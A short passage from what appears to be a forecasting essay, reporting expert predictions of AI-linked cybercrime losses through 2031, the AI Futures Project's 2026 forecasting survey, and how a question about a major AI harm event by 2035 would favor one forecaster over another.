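The experts also forecast the losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which came to almost $21 billion in 2025. They expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, they expected $46 billion if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* collected forecasts for the end of 2026 on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. In the 2025 round, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care.

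Most of these questions measure how fast AI is improving or spreading. The question about a major harm event comes closest to measuring danger, and it is one of the few for which a period without such an event would be evidence. If none has happened by 2035, that will favor a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance over the panel's experts by about 1.4 to 1, whereas if one has happened, that will favor the experts by 6 to 1.
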